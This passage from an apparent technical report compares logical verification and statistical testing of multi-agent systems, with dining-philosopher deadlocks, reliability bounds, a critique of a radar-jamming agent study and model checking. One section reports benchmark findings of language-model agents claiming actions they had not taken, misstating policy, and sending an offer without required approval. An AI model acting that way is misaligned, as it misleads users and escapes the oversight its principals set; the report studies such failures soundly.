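| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.557 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.585 |
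| Instruction to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |

Three of the changes eliminated deadlocks from the sample, but the number of meals varied among them by a factor of almost three, so a deadlock count can't replace a performance measure either.

Under the fixed rule, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones take their left. It can be proved that if every philosopher obeys this rule, they can't all end up holding one fork each. The runs test whether the language model obeys it. All 20 runs gave the same number of meals per step to three decimal places, so they may have followed the same course, in which case they count as little more than one observation.

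Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. The results for Gemini support the part about the protocol. However, the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under one protocol, so the choice of model seems to matter too. All five models date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

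### Successful runs that break rules

A run can also count as a success even if the agent broke a rule along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined simulated customer-service tasks that three language models had each attempted four times. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark marked as successes contained a violation, such as misstating the company's policy or claiming an action that the agent had not taken. When the researchers required a success without violations in all four attempts, the agents passed only 2% to 24% of the tasks. GPT-5 was both one of the agents and the judge, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgement.

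*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with much newer models on 100 simulated office tasks. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50.0% in all three. In one task, the agent managed a television schedule and needed the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. In two of the three runs it made the offer without approval, which violated a safety property in the sense introduced earlier. In one of those runs it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser already had the email.

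Across models, more reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30% but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. An overall score can therefore improve substantially while forbidden actions remain almost as common as before.

### Faults too rare for the sample

A system can contain a fault that a test is very unlikely to reveal. In the simplest dining philosophers program, every philosopher takes the left fork first. Suppose the scheduler picks one philosopher at random for each turn. The program can deadlock within the first *N* turns only if those turns go to *N* different philosophers. This happens in *N*! of the *N*ᴺ equally likely sequences of turns, so the probability is *N*!/*N*ᴺ.

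| Philosophers | Chance of deadlock in the first *N* turns | Runs of *N* turns for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.84% | 77 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 8,254 |
| 20 | about 2 in 100 million | about 129 million |

The logical fault is the same in each row. A model checker that can handle the number of states would find a counterexample for every table, but 1,000 short test runs would almost certainly miss the deadlock at the largest table.

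A long enough run will almost surely reach the deadlock. With five philosophers, at most two can be eating at once. If they put down their forks and then everyone without a fork takes the left one, the table deadlocks. This takes at most seven turns, so from any state the scheduler has at least a 1 in 78,125 (5⁷) chance of picking that sequence next. The probability of avoiding deadlock forever is therefore zero. The same argument works for any number of philosophers, although the wait may be much longer.

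Five philosophers deadlock after about 31 turns on average. A tester who restarts the table after every five turns would see one deadlock per 130 turns, because restarting interrupts runs that are on their way to deadlock. A test made of short runs can therefore make a system look more reliable than it will be in continuous use.

### What clean runs establish

Suppose that *n* independent runs all finish without a deadlock. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

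(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a deadlock | Upper bound on the deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Gemini's clean record with three rounds of messages is therefore compatible with a deadlock in about one run in seven. *DPBench* gives an upper limit of 16.1% because it uses a two-sided interval. The Remote Agent team's roughly 3,000 runs on Earth could rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, even if those runs were independent and typical of the flight.

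Safety tests of language models have the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 313 prompts, the model has a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful output. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest test the paper reviews has only 2,100.

Evaluators can sometimes learn more from each trial than whether it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast can cover failures much rarer than 3/*n*, but only if the trend continues. A deadlock that depends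 on one exact order of moves may show no such trend in testing.

### A billion hours without a failure

Some systems need failure rates far too low for tests to confirm. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. A single failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

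Testing can take much less time for a system that receives few inputs. If it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Redundancy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each action, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if the programmers made similar mistakes, joint failures might occur once in 10 million hours. Even at that rate, testers would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 years, so they couldn't use a clean record to distinguish two rates that differ by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions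 of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to agents that check each other's work, especially if they run on the same language model.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a system's failure rate should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will last another *t* hours is

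*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

By this estimate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion.

Fixing faults as testing reveals them improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

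Someone who already has good reason to expect very few failures needs less testing. A proof that a protocol can't deadlock could provide part of that reason, and Littlewood and Strigini discuss using proofs to simplify the assessment. But they warn that a proof can contain mistakes and doesn't close the gap, described earlier, between the model and the system.

Cheaper computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that these tests shift the doubt to the test equipment and the method for judging whether an output is correct. They also deny that their earlier paper set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

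### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that future runs resemble the sampled ones. The philosophers' program shows how much can depend on the scheduler alone:

| Scheduler | Deadlock in the first *N* turns, 5 philosophers | 20 philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each philosopher three turns in a row | 0% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 3.84% | about 0.000002% |
| Gives each philosopher one turn in order | 100% | 100% |

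With three turns in a row, each philosopher can take both forks and put them down before anyone else moves, so they never deadlock. With one turn each, they all take their left forks and always deadlock. No number of clean runs with three turns in a row would reveal the deadlock that occurs with one. An adversary who controls the order of turns can also force the deadlock every time, even if it is rare under random scheduling.

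Deadlock rates can also vary with the number of agents. In *DPBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of simultaneous runs with five philosophers but 10% with ten. A designer who tested only with ten could badly underestimate the risk of deadlock with five.

Heavier loads can expose faults in the same way. NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft repeatedly reset its computer after landing. The cause was a *priority inversion*, in which an urgent task waits for a resource held by a less urgent one, while tasks of medium urgency keep the less urgent one from running. Reeves (1999), in *Priority Inversion*, explains that the fault appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and its medium-urgency tasks were very busy. The team had tested what it considered the best case for data rates and scientific activity, but the real mission exceeded it. The engineers had seen the problem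 before landing, but they couldn't reproduce it and focused on the landing software instead. After the resets on Mars, they repeated the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours.

The power cut that hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003 involved a software fault that had stayed hidden for even longer. Two processes in an Ohio utility's alarm software changed the same data at once, and the alarms stopped without warning. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a manager at the manufacturer, GE Energy, said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

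By the rule above, three million hours without a failure rule out rates higher than about one failure per million hours. But more than 100 utilities used the software, and if each ran one copy continuously, that rate would still mean almost one failure a year among them. The bound is also an average over all hours, but the bug needed an unusual combination of events and alarms. That combination is more likely while a power failure is developing, which is when operators most need the alarms to work.

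### Counting deadlocks directly

Statistical testing can also measure deadlock. Testers can count deadlocked runs, calculate a confidence interval for the rate, and compare two systems, as the *DPBench* figures allow. This answers the objection that averages hide deadlocks, provided that someone has defined deadlock and that deadlocks occur in the test runs.

Testers have to define a failure before they can count it, and the definition isn't always obvious. If they count only robots that stop moving, they will miss livelocks. If they count every time-out, they will also include robots that are merely slow. Testers can't count faults that nobody has thought of, although an unexplained delay may lead someone to look for them.

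Even with a good definition, comparing the rates of rare events takes many runs. Suppose a new traffic rule cuts the deadlock rate from one in 1,000 runs to one in 2,000. By the usual approximation, an evaluator needs about 47,000 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Testers can make a suspected fault appear sooner by interfering with the schedule. GE Energy's engineers did this by slowing their system down and inserting delays while feeding it alarms. They identified the bug about eight weeks after the blackout, although it could occur only within a window of milliseconds. This technique can show that a fault exists, but the failure rate in such runs doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. It also works best when testers already have some idea where to put the delays.

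## An air defence study examined with both methods

In *Agent-Based Decision Making for Integrated Air Defence Systems*, Das and Mukherjee (2011) tested their proposal on two simulated agents. The version cited earlier is the one they posted online in 2019. One agent assigns interceptor aircraft to attackers. The other is simpler and decides whether an enemy is jamming a surveillance radar. Its rules are short enough to check by hand. Figures credited to a paper below come from that paper, and all other calculations are this report's.

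### The radar agent's rules

A jammer sends out signals that hide real targets from a radar or fill its screen with false ones. The agent looks for sudden changes in the number of targets the radar detects. If the radar detects *n*ₜ targets at one moment and *n*ₜ₊₁ at the next, the relative change is

|(*n*ₜ − *n*ₜ₊₁) / *n*ₜ|

The agent then compares this index with two thresholds:

| Relative change | Response |
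|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No action |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | Frequency hopping |
| Above 0.75 | Switch off |

In frequency hopping, the radar keeps changing its transmission frequency so that the jammer can't easily follow. Experts chose the threshold of 0.5.

The agent has four modes, which its program represents as goals: *hop*, *switch off*, *sense* and *sleep*. Its goal inference rules have the same form as the delivery robot's first four. If the radar is jammed, the agent may adopt *switch off* or *hop*, each only if it doesn't have the other. *Switch off* then permits *sleep*, and *hop* permits *sense*. The method of van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore gives two extensions for a jammed radar, {switch off, sleep} and {hop, sense}. Das and Mukherjee list the other four pairs of goals as conflicts, so this part of their analysis is correct. When the radar isn't jammed, none of the rules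 applies and the agent has no goals, not even *sense*. That may be deliberate, if the radar senses by default.

While the simulation runs, the agent compares its current state with the list of conflicts. If the state matches one, the agent throws an exception, an error that interrupts normal execution. This is a form of monitoring, because it can only catch conflicts in runs that happen, although Das and Mukherjee say that it validates the agent logically. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019), a companion paper on a similar radar agent, reports that no conflict occurred in 500 runs. If those runs were independent, they would only rule out conflict rates above about 0.6%. The two extensions rule out conflicts in every run, if the program follows the rules.

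### Gaps in the printed rule

The exception only concerns conflicting goals, so it can't reveal situations for which the agent has no instruction. The printed rule leaves at least one such situation. If the radar detects 20 targets and then 10, the relative change is exactly 0.5. The rule only covers changes below or above 0.5, so it calls for neither "no action" nor a response to jamming.

Checking for such gaps is routine for other kinds of rules. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) describes tools that search business decision tables for missing and overlapping rules. An engineer could also use a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, to find a number that meets neither condition. It would return 0.5, the only number that is neither below 0.5 nor above it.

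Unclear boundaries are common in written requirements. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic several times, and used a solver to compare the translations. For 12 of the requirements, the translations weren't all equivalent. In their illustration, the translations of a temperature range differ on whether the endpoints, 33°C and 40°C, are allowed.

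The radar rule also fails when the count is zero, because the index then requires division by zero. If a radar detects nothing while it is switched off, the agent's own response to jamming would produce a zero count.

A more serious inconsistency is that the paper's text defines the index as a relative difference, as above, but its algorithm computes a ratio of the two counts. If the radar detects 20 targets twice in a row, the relative difference is 0, so the agent should do nothing. But the algorithm's ratio is 1, which is above 0.75, so the agent switches off the radar even though the count has not changed.

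Even the relative difference only reacts to changes. Suppose a jammer hides most of the targets for a while, and the target counts are 20, 4, 4, 4, 20. The four relative changes are 0.8, 0, 0 and 4. The rule signals jamming when the jammer starts and again when it stops, but calls for no action in between. An agent that remembered the first alarm could avoid this, but the printed rule doesn't store earlier alarms. A temporal logic property such as "whenever the jammer is on, the agent treats the radar as jammed" would expose the problem if the model included the jammer.

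Das and Mukherjee tested the agent on 500 random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. These numbers can take any real value, such as 17.3862, so a change is almost never exactly 0.5 and a count is almost never exactly zero. Actual target counts are whole numbers. Rounding the same numbers would have produced a change of exactly 0.5 about 11 times in 500, and a count of zero two or three times. The test missed both faults because of how it generated the counts, and a longer test of the same kind would have missed them too.

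### How often noise alone looks like jamming

Because the counts are random, we can also calculate how often we should expect the agent to report jamming when there is none. Let *X* be one count and *Y* the next, and assume they are independent. The agent reports no jamming if *Y* lies between 0.5*X* and 1.5*X*.

First, *Y* − 1.5*X* is normally distributed with mean 20 − 30 = −10 and standard deviation √(10² + 15²) = 18.03. *Y* is below 1.5*X* when this difference is negative, which means it is less than 10/18.03 = 0.555 standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this is 0.710.

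Similarly, *Y* − 0.5*X* has mean 20 − 10 = 10 and standard deviation √(10² + 5²) = 11.18. *Y* is below 0.5*X* when this difference is negative, which is more than 10/11.18 = 0.894 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this is 0.186.

The probability that the agent reports no jamming is the difference, 0.710 − 0.186 = 0.525 before rounding. It reports jamming the other 47.5% of the time, although the counts contain nothing but noise. (About 2% of the random counts are negative, which is impossible for real targets, but this changes the result by less than 0.1 percentage points.)

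In 500 samples, that would be about 237 reports of jamming. The study's table has 231, or 46.2%. Allowing for the dependence between neighbouring changes, which share a count, the total has a standard deviation of about 13, so the reported figure is what noise alone would be expected to produce. It also suggests that the simulation used the relative difference rather than the ratio, which would have exceeded 0.5 about 80% of the time.

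Das and Mukherjee note that 231 is close to the "Jamming Factor", which they introduced into the simulation as random noise. But two similar totals don't show that the agent reported jamming at the right times. Without a record of when the radar was jammed, nobody can calculate the agent's accuracy from the 231.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives 231 of 500 as 41%, when it is 46.2%, and says that the radar switched off 91 times, while the table has 97. The split between the two responses doesn't fit the thresholds either. Noise should make the agent switch the radar off about 30% of the time and hop about 17% of the time, but the table reports 19.4% and 26.8%. Those figures would fit much better the other way round, so the labels may have been swapped.

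The companion paper reports the same 231 of 500, again as 41%. It also reports the same 91, but as the number of messages the radar agent sent. However, its counts came from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for numbers of independent events. With a mean of 20, Poisson counts vary much less than the original counts. If the threshold was still 0.5, noise should have triggered about 58 reports of jamming in 500. The matching figures suggest that both papers describe the same runs. If so, at least one describes the input wrongly.

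More generally, the rate of false alarms depends heavily on how much the counts normally vary:

| Random counts with a mean of 20 | Changes that the agent reports as jamming |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 47.5% |
| Every value from 10 to 30 equally likely | 25% |
| Poisson | 12% |

More advanced detectors have the same difficulty. *Subspace-based Second-Order Detection Architectures for Radar Signals* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold didn't keep its detector's false-alarm rate steady when jammer power and background echoes varied, so the detector had to be modified.

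Das and Mukherjee say they assumed a false-alarm probability of 5%, far below 47.5%. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms down to 5% wouldn't fix the rule, because the agent would no longer notice a jammer that hides targets. With their random counts, the number of targets more than doubles about 16% of the time, which gives an index above 1, so the threshold would have to be well above 1. But a fall in the count can never give an index above 1, even if every target disappears.

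### What a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures

For their performance measure, Das and Mukherjee used the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, which checks whether a sample is compatible with a given probability distribution. For each value *x*, the test compares the share of the sample that is at most *x* with the share that the distribution predicts. The test statistic *D* is the largest difference between the two shares across all values of *x*. If 60% of a sample is at most 10 and the distribution predicts 50%, *D* is at least 0.10.

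The null hypothesis is that the sample came from the distribution, so a large *D* is evidence against it. *Phase space parametrization of rain* (2012), a paper on raindrop sizes, gives the 5% critical value for samples of more than 35 as 1.3581/√*N*, which is 0.061 for 500 observations. Das and Mukherjee report distances of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.032 for three distributions, and treat the smallest, for the binomial distribution, as the best result. All three distances are below 0.061, so the test rejects none of the three distributions.

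A good fit is no evidence that the agent's decisions were correct. Each decision has only two possible values, such as "jammed" or "not jammed". A *Bernoulli distribution*, the binomial distribution for a single trial, describes any such variable and has one parameter, the rate of one of the two values. If an analyst estimates this rate from the decisions, the two curves are identical and *D* is zero, however bad the decisions were. If the rate comes from somewhere else, *D* is the difference between that rate and the observed one. For two-valued decisions, a distance of 0.009 would mean a difference of 0.9 percentage points.

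Suppose the radar was jammed in 230 of 500 periods. Three very different agents could each report jamming 231 times:

| Agent | Reports in 230 jammed periods | Reports in 270 clear periods | *D* for a fitted Bernoulli distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 220 | 11 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 106 | 125 | 0 |
| Reports only when the radar is clear | 0 | 231 | 0 |

The study doesn't meet the conditions for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test either. Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan (2024), in *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit*, explain that the test was designed for independent, continuous data and a distribution specified in advance, and they list violations of each condition among its common misuses. The radar agent's decisions are discrete, and neighbouring ones depend on a shared count. Estimating a parameter from the sample also brings the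 hypothesised distribution closer to the data, so the standard critical value is too large and the test rejects too rarely.

*Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to continuous data with dependent observations and estimated parameters. The method resamples blocks of neighbouring observations, which preserves much of their dependence, and re-estimates the parameters for each new sample. This could help with the index itself, but the test would still only compare the shapes of two curves.

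The index needs a better description. According to Das and Mukherjee, its distribution is very similar to Student's *t* with 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If the index followed the standard form of that distribution, 67% of its values would be more than 0.5 away from zero, and the agent would have reported jamming about 333 times in 500, not 231.

In the companion paper, Das applies the test the wrong way round. The distance there is 0.6623 and the critical value is 0.136685. Das describes the method as rejecting the null hypothesis when the distance is larger than the critical value, but accepts it here and takes this as an indication of jamming. A distance of 0.66 means that the two curves differ by 66 percentage points at some value, which is a very poor fit. The critical value also corresponds to a sample of just under 100, although Das reports 500 runs.

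### A better test

A test of the radar agent should use periods in which the evaluator knows whether the jammer is on. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but the agent should not be able to see the labels. Mehrabian and Kaddoum (2025), in *Cooperative Jamming Detection Using Low-Rank Structure of Received Signal Matrix*, similarly test the null hypothesis that the jammer is off against the alternative that it is on. Friendly transmitters are active in both cases, so the detector has to distinguish jamming from ordinary traffic. In the radar agent's test, aircraft should likewise come and go during both clear and jammed periods.

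Two rates describe the agent's performance. The *miss rate* is the share of jammed periods in which it reports no jamming, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clear periods in which it reports jamming. In the table above, the first agent has a miss rate of 4.3% and a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, while the second has rates of 54% and 46%. An evaluator needs both rates, because an agent that always reports jamming has a miss rate of 0% but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

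Radar engineers usually fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure detection. *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026), for example, sets its threshold from background data with the targets removed, so that only a chosen share of the background exceeds it. Setting a threshold accurately takes many samples. *Subspace-based Second-Order Detection Architectures for Radar Signals* sets the number of trials at 100 divided by the intended false-alarm rate, which is a million trials for a rate of 0.0001. The same formula gives 2,000 trials for the 5% rate that Das and Mukherjee assumed.

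The evaluator should then measure both rates on new periods, because a preset false-alarm rate can differ from the measured one, as *CT-CFAR* (2025) points out. About 200 independent clear periods are enough to estimate a rate near 5% to within 3 percentage points. Each period should count as one observation, however many target counts it contains.

A hypothesis test can show whether the agent detects jamming at all. The null hypothesis is that the agent is equally likely to report jamming whether the jammer is on or off. Suppose it reports jamming in 110 of 200 jammed periods and 95 of 200 clear ones. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so these results would be compatible with an agent that can't tell the difference. The evaluator should repeat the test with stronger and weaker jammers and with busier and quieter skies, because the false-alarm rate depends heavily on normal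 variation.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how common jamming is. If only 1% of periods are jammed, even the nearly perfect agent in the table would be right in only about one in five reports. Every false alarm could also leave the radar switched off when it is needed.

The study therefore provides almost no evidence that its radar agent works, but its general argument for using both methods doesn't depend on the agent working, and the agent's faults support it. The missing instruction at exactly 0.5 would barely change the rate of alarms, so a performance test could easily overlook it, while a logical check finds it at once. The 47.5% false-alarm rate involves no conflict between goals, so the logical check that Das and Mukherjee used would not reveal it. Their evaluation found neither fault because it checked only for conflicting goals and measured only the shape of a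 distribution.

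## Methods that answer both questions from one model

The radar study needed a logical check for one fault and a performance measure for another. Engineers can get both kinds of answer from a single model if it includes probabilities. Probabilistic model checking works through all the model's states to get these answers, while statistical model checking samples runs.

### Adding probabilities to the philosophers

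A *Markov chain* is a model in which every move has a probability that depends only on the current state. The simplest dining philosophers program becomes a Markov chain if the scheduler picks one of the five philosophers at random for each turn, and a philosopher who can't move loses the turn. The model still has 82 states, but it can now answer questions such as "what is the probability of deadlock within 100 turns?" In PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the query looks like this:

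P=? [ F<=100 "deadlock" ]

F means "eventually", and the number limits how many steps that may take. Storm is another tool that answers such queries.

The calculation works backwards from the deadlock. If four philosophers hold their left forks and the fifth holds nothing, the scheduler picks the fifth with probability 1/5, so the chance of deadlock within one turn is 0.2. With two philosophers still holding nothing, the scheduler has to pick one of them and then the other, so the chance of deadlock within two turns is 2/5 × 0.2 = 0.08. Three more steps back lead to the start and the 3.84% given earlier for five turns. In general, the chance *pₖ*(*s*) of deadlock within *k* turns from state *s* is

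*pₖ*(*s*) = Σ (probability of moving from *s* to *s′*) × *pₖ₋₁*(*s′*)

where the sum covers every possible next state *s′*. The chance is always 1 in the deadlocked state, and *p₀* is 0 everywhere else. After 100 rounds of this calculation, the answer for the starting state is about 98%.

The same model can measure performance. PRISM lets users attach a number, called a *reward*, to states or moves, and computes the average total. If each meal earns a reward of 1, the average total before deadlock is about 3.4 meals. If each turn earns 1, it is about 31 turns.

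A *Markov decision process* contains both probabilities and nondeterministic choices. *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins and colleagues, 2012) explains that adding a scheduler to settle every choice turns the process back into a Markov chain. If the engineer leaves the order of turns open, the tool can compute the highest and lowest probabilities any scheduler could produce. It uses the same backward calculation but takes the largest or smallest value over the scheduler's options instead of the average.

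| Scheduler | Probability of deadlock within 100 turns |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 100% |
| Picks a philosopher at random | about 98% |
| Best case | 0% |

The worst and best cases include the two orderly schedulers described earlier. The scheduler that gives each agent one turn at a time forces the deadlock in five turns, while the one that gives each agent three turns in a row avoids it.

The highest probability of a violation under any scheduler can also be used to check whether a safety property holds in every run. In a finite model, the property does so exactly when that probability is 0. The repaired program, in which one philosopher takes the forks in the opposite order, meets this condition. The condition is not enough for liveness properties, which can hold with probability 1 and still fail in some runs, as with the coin-tossing robot in the one-cell aisle.

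RoboStar, a robotics research group at the University of York, ran several such queries on one PRISM model of a robot that has to visit every cell of a grid. The model had no deadlock. The robot could cover the grid in as many steps as there are cells, but the probability of doing so was only 1 in 65,536. Within a longer limit, the probability of covering the grid was 97.5%. Adding probabilities does not prevent state explosion. For the last query, the model had almost 41 million states and took 23 minutes to build, and computing the answer took another 8.7 hours.

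### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

Statistical model checking avoids the search by running the model many times, checking each run against a property, and treating the results as a series of passes and failures. *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018) gives the example of a communication system in which the probability of having more than five messages in a queue within some time limit must be below 0.01.

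The number of runs depends on the precision the engineer wants, not on the number of states. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* independent runs each pass with the same probability, the chance that the observed pass rate is off by *e* or more is at most

2 exp(−2*ne*²)

Setting this equal to an acceptable risk *d* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, *e* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.05, so *n* = 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The same number is enough for five philosophers or for 40, even though the model with 40 has two quadrillion states, too many for any search to list. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds only 44%.

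The formula gives a conservative number of runs because it covers every possible true probability. By the usual normal approximation, about 9,600 runs are enough when the true probability is near 50%, and about 380 when it is near 1%. An error of one percentage point is also too large for many purposes. For example, if the true deadlock rate is 1%, an estimate of 2% is within that error but twice the true rate.

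*Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2011) uses this kind of bound in UPPAAL SMC, an extension of the model checker UPPAAL. In one of its models, which resembles the narrow aisle, several trains have to cross a single-track bridge, and a controller stops approaching trains while the bridge is occupied. UPPAAL can establish that two trains are never on the bridge together. UPPAAL SMC can use the same model to estimate the probability that the first train crosses within 50 time units.

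Because the runs are independent, many computers can share the work. In one test on a model of the Firewire communication protocol, the time fell from 622 seconds on one processor core to 8.5 seconds on 128.

Using one model for both questions is convenient, but someone has to choose the probabilities. In UPPAAL SMC, a component with a limited waiting time is generally equally likely to move at any moment within the limit, and one that can wait indefinitely has an exponentially distributed delay. These defaults are reasonable, but real trains may not follow them.

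### Wald's sequential test

Engineers who need only a decision can often stop much sooner. Suppose a deadlock rate of 1% is acceptable, a rate of 5% isn't, and the engineer wants a risk of about 5% for each kind of mistake. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* updates this ratio after every run:

(probability of the results so far if the rate is 5%) / (probability of the same results if it is 1%)

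The ratio starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a deadlock multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5. With α as the risk of wrongly accepting the higher rate and β as the risk of wrongly accepting the lower one, the rules are:

- Accept the higher rate if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19 here.
- Accept the lower rate if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19 here.
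- Otherwise, carry out another run.

If no run deadlocks, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 72 runs, and the engineer accepts the lower rate. Two deadlocks in the first eight runs are enough for the engineer to accept the higher rate. For example, if the first two runs deadlock, the ratio is already 25. After eight runs, it takes at least three deadlocks, because the clean runs in between have lowered the ratio, and about 39 clean runs cancel out one deadlock.

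A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 181 runs and accepts the lower rate if at most four deadlock. Wald's test takes roughly 110 runs on average when the true rate is 1%. The average is highest when the true rate is around 2.5%, because the evidence from deadlocks then roughly balances the evidence from clean runs.

*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes both tests but swaps Wald's two acceptance rules. It explains that his limits are approximate, so in the deadlock example either risk could be as high as 5.3%, although the two can't add up to more than 10%. In practice, both risks are often lower than planned. In one example with planned risks of 20% and 10%, 10,000 simulated tests gave 17.5% and 8.2%.

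Legay and Delahaye call the range between the two rates the *indifference region*. If the true rate is 3%, the test may accept either value, and neither answer counts as an error. Accepting 1% therefore doesn't establish that the rate is as low as 1%. By the formula given earlier, 72 clean runs rule out only rates above about 4.1%.

Running a sequential test on several computers can bias it. Suppose a deadlocked run ends after a few seconds but a clean one takes a minute. If the engineer counts results as they arrive, the deadlocks come in first and may push the ratio to 19 before the clean runs have finished. Håkan Younes solves this by fixing in advance the order in which results count, and Bulychev and colleagues extend this solution.

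Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, propose a test that starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before any runs. In one of their examples, two robots wander over a grid, and the test checks whether the probability of a collision within a set number of steps stays below a limit. Their test needed fewer samples than a test based on Wald's.

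The saving depends partly on what the error limits mean. Suppose every deadlock rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first, and the engineer tests whether the true rate is at most 3%, with a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly accepting that it is. Fifteen runs without a deadlock are then enough to accept. But a system that deadlocks in 5% of its runs has a 46% chance of producing 15 such runs. The 5% limit applies to the average risk over all the unacceptable rates in the prior, most of which are so high that 15 runs without a deadlock would almost never happen. An engineer worried about rates just above 3% needs a different prior or many more runs.

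### Open choices, endless runs and rare events

Sampling requires a probability for every choice. If the model leaves the order of turns open, a simulator can't produce a run without a rule for choosing which agent moves first. The simulator could choose at random, but the resulting estimate would apply only to random schedulers, and results under the worst-case scheduler could be far worse.

Henriques and colleagues search for a bad scheduler by trial and error. For the philosophers, their method would begin with a random scheduler and sample runs. For each choice in each state, it would record how often runs with that choice ended in deadlock. It would then make the most dangerous choices more likely and sample again. After several rounds, ordinary statistical model checking would estimate the deadlock rate under the resulting scheduler.

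If this rate is too high, the scheduler that the search found is a counterexample. If the rate is acceptable, a worse scheduler may still exist, and repeating the search only raises confidence that there isn't one. The search also has to learn from deadlocks. With 20 philosophers and runs of 20 turns, a random scheduler almost never produces a deadlock, so the first round would almost certainly provide no information about which choices are dangerous.

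Properties without a deadline are also difficult to check, because a finite run often can't show whether they hold. Legay and Delahaye describe a method for some of these properties that adds probabilities to the model, but they call it extremely slow. The usual solution is to set a deadline and accept that the answer applies only up to that point.

*Monte Carlo model checking* describes an algorithm that samples random walks through a finite model until each walk returns to a state it has already visited. The walk then contains a loop, so it can reveal liveness violations such as the starvation described earlier. If each walk has at least a probability ε of finding a violation, the number of walks needed to miss all violations with a probability of at most δ is

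ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

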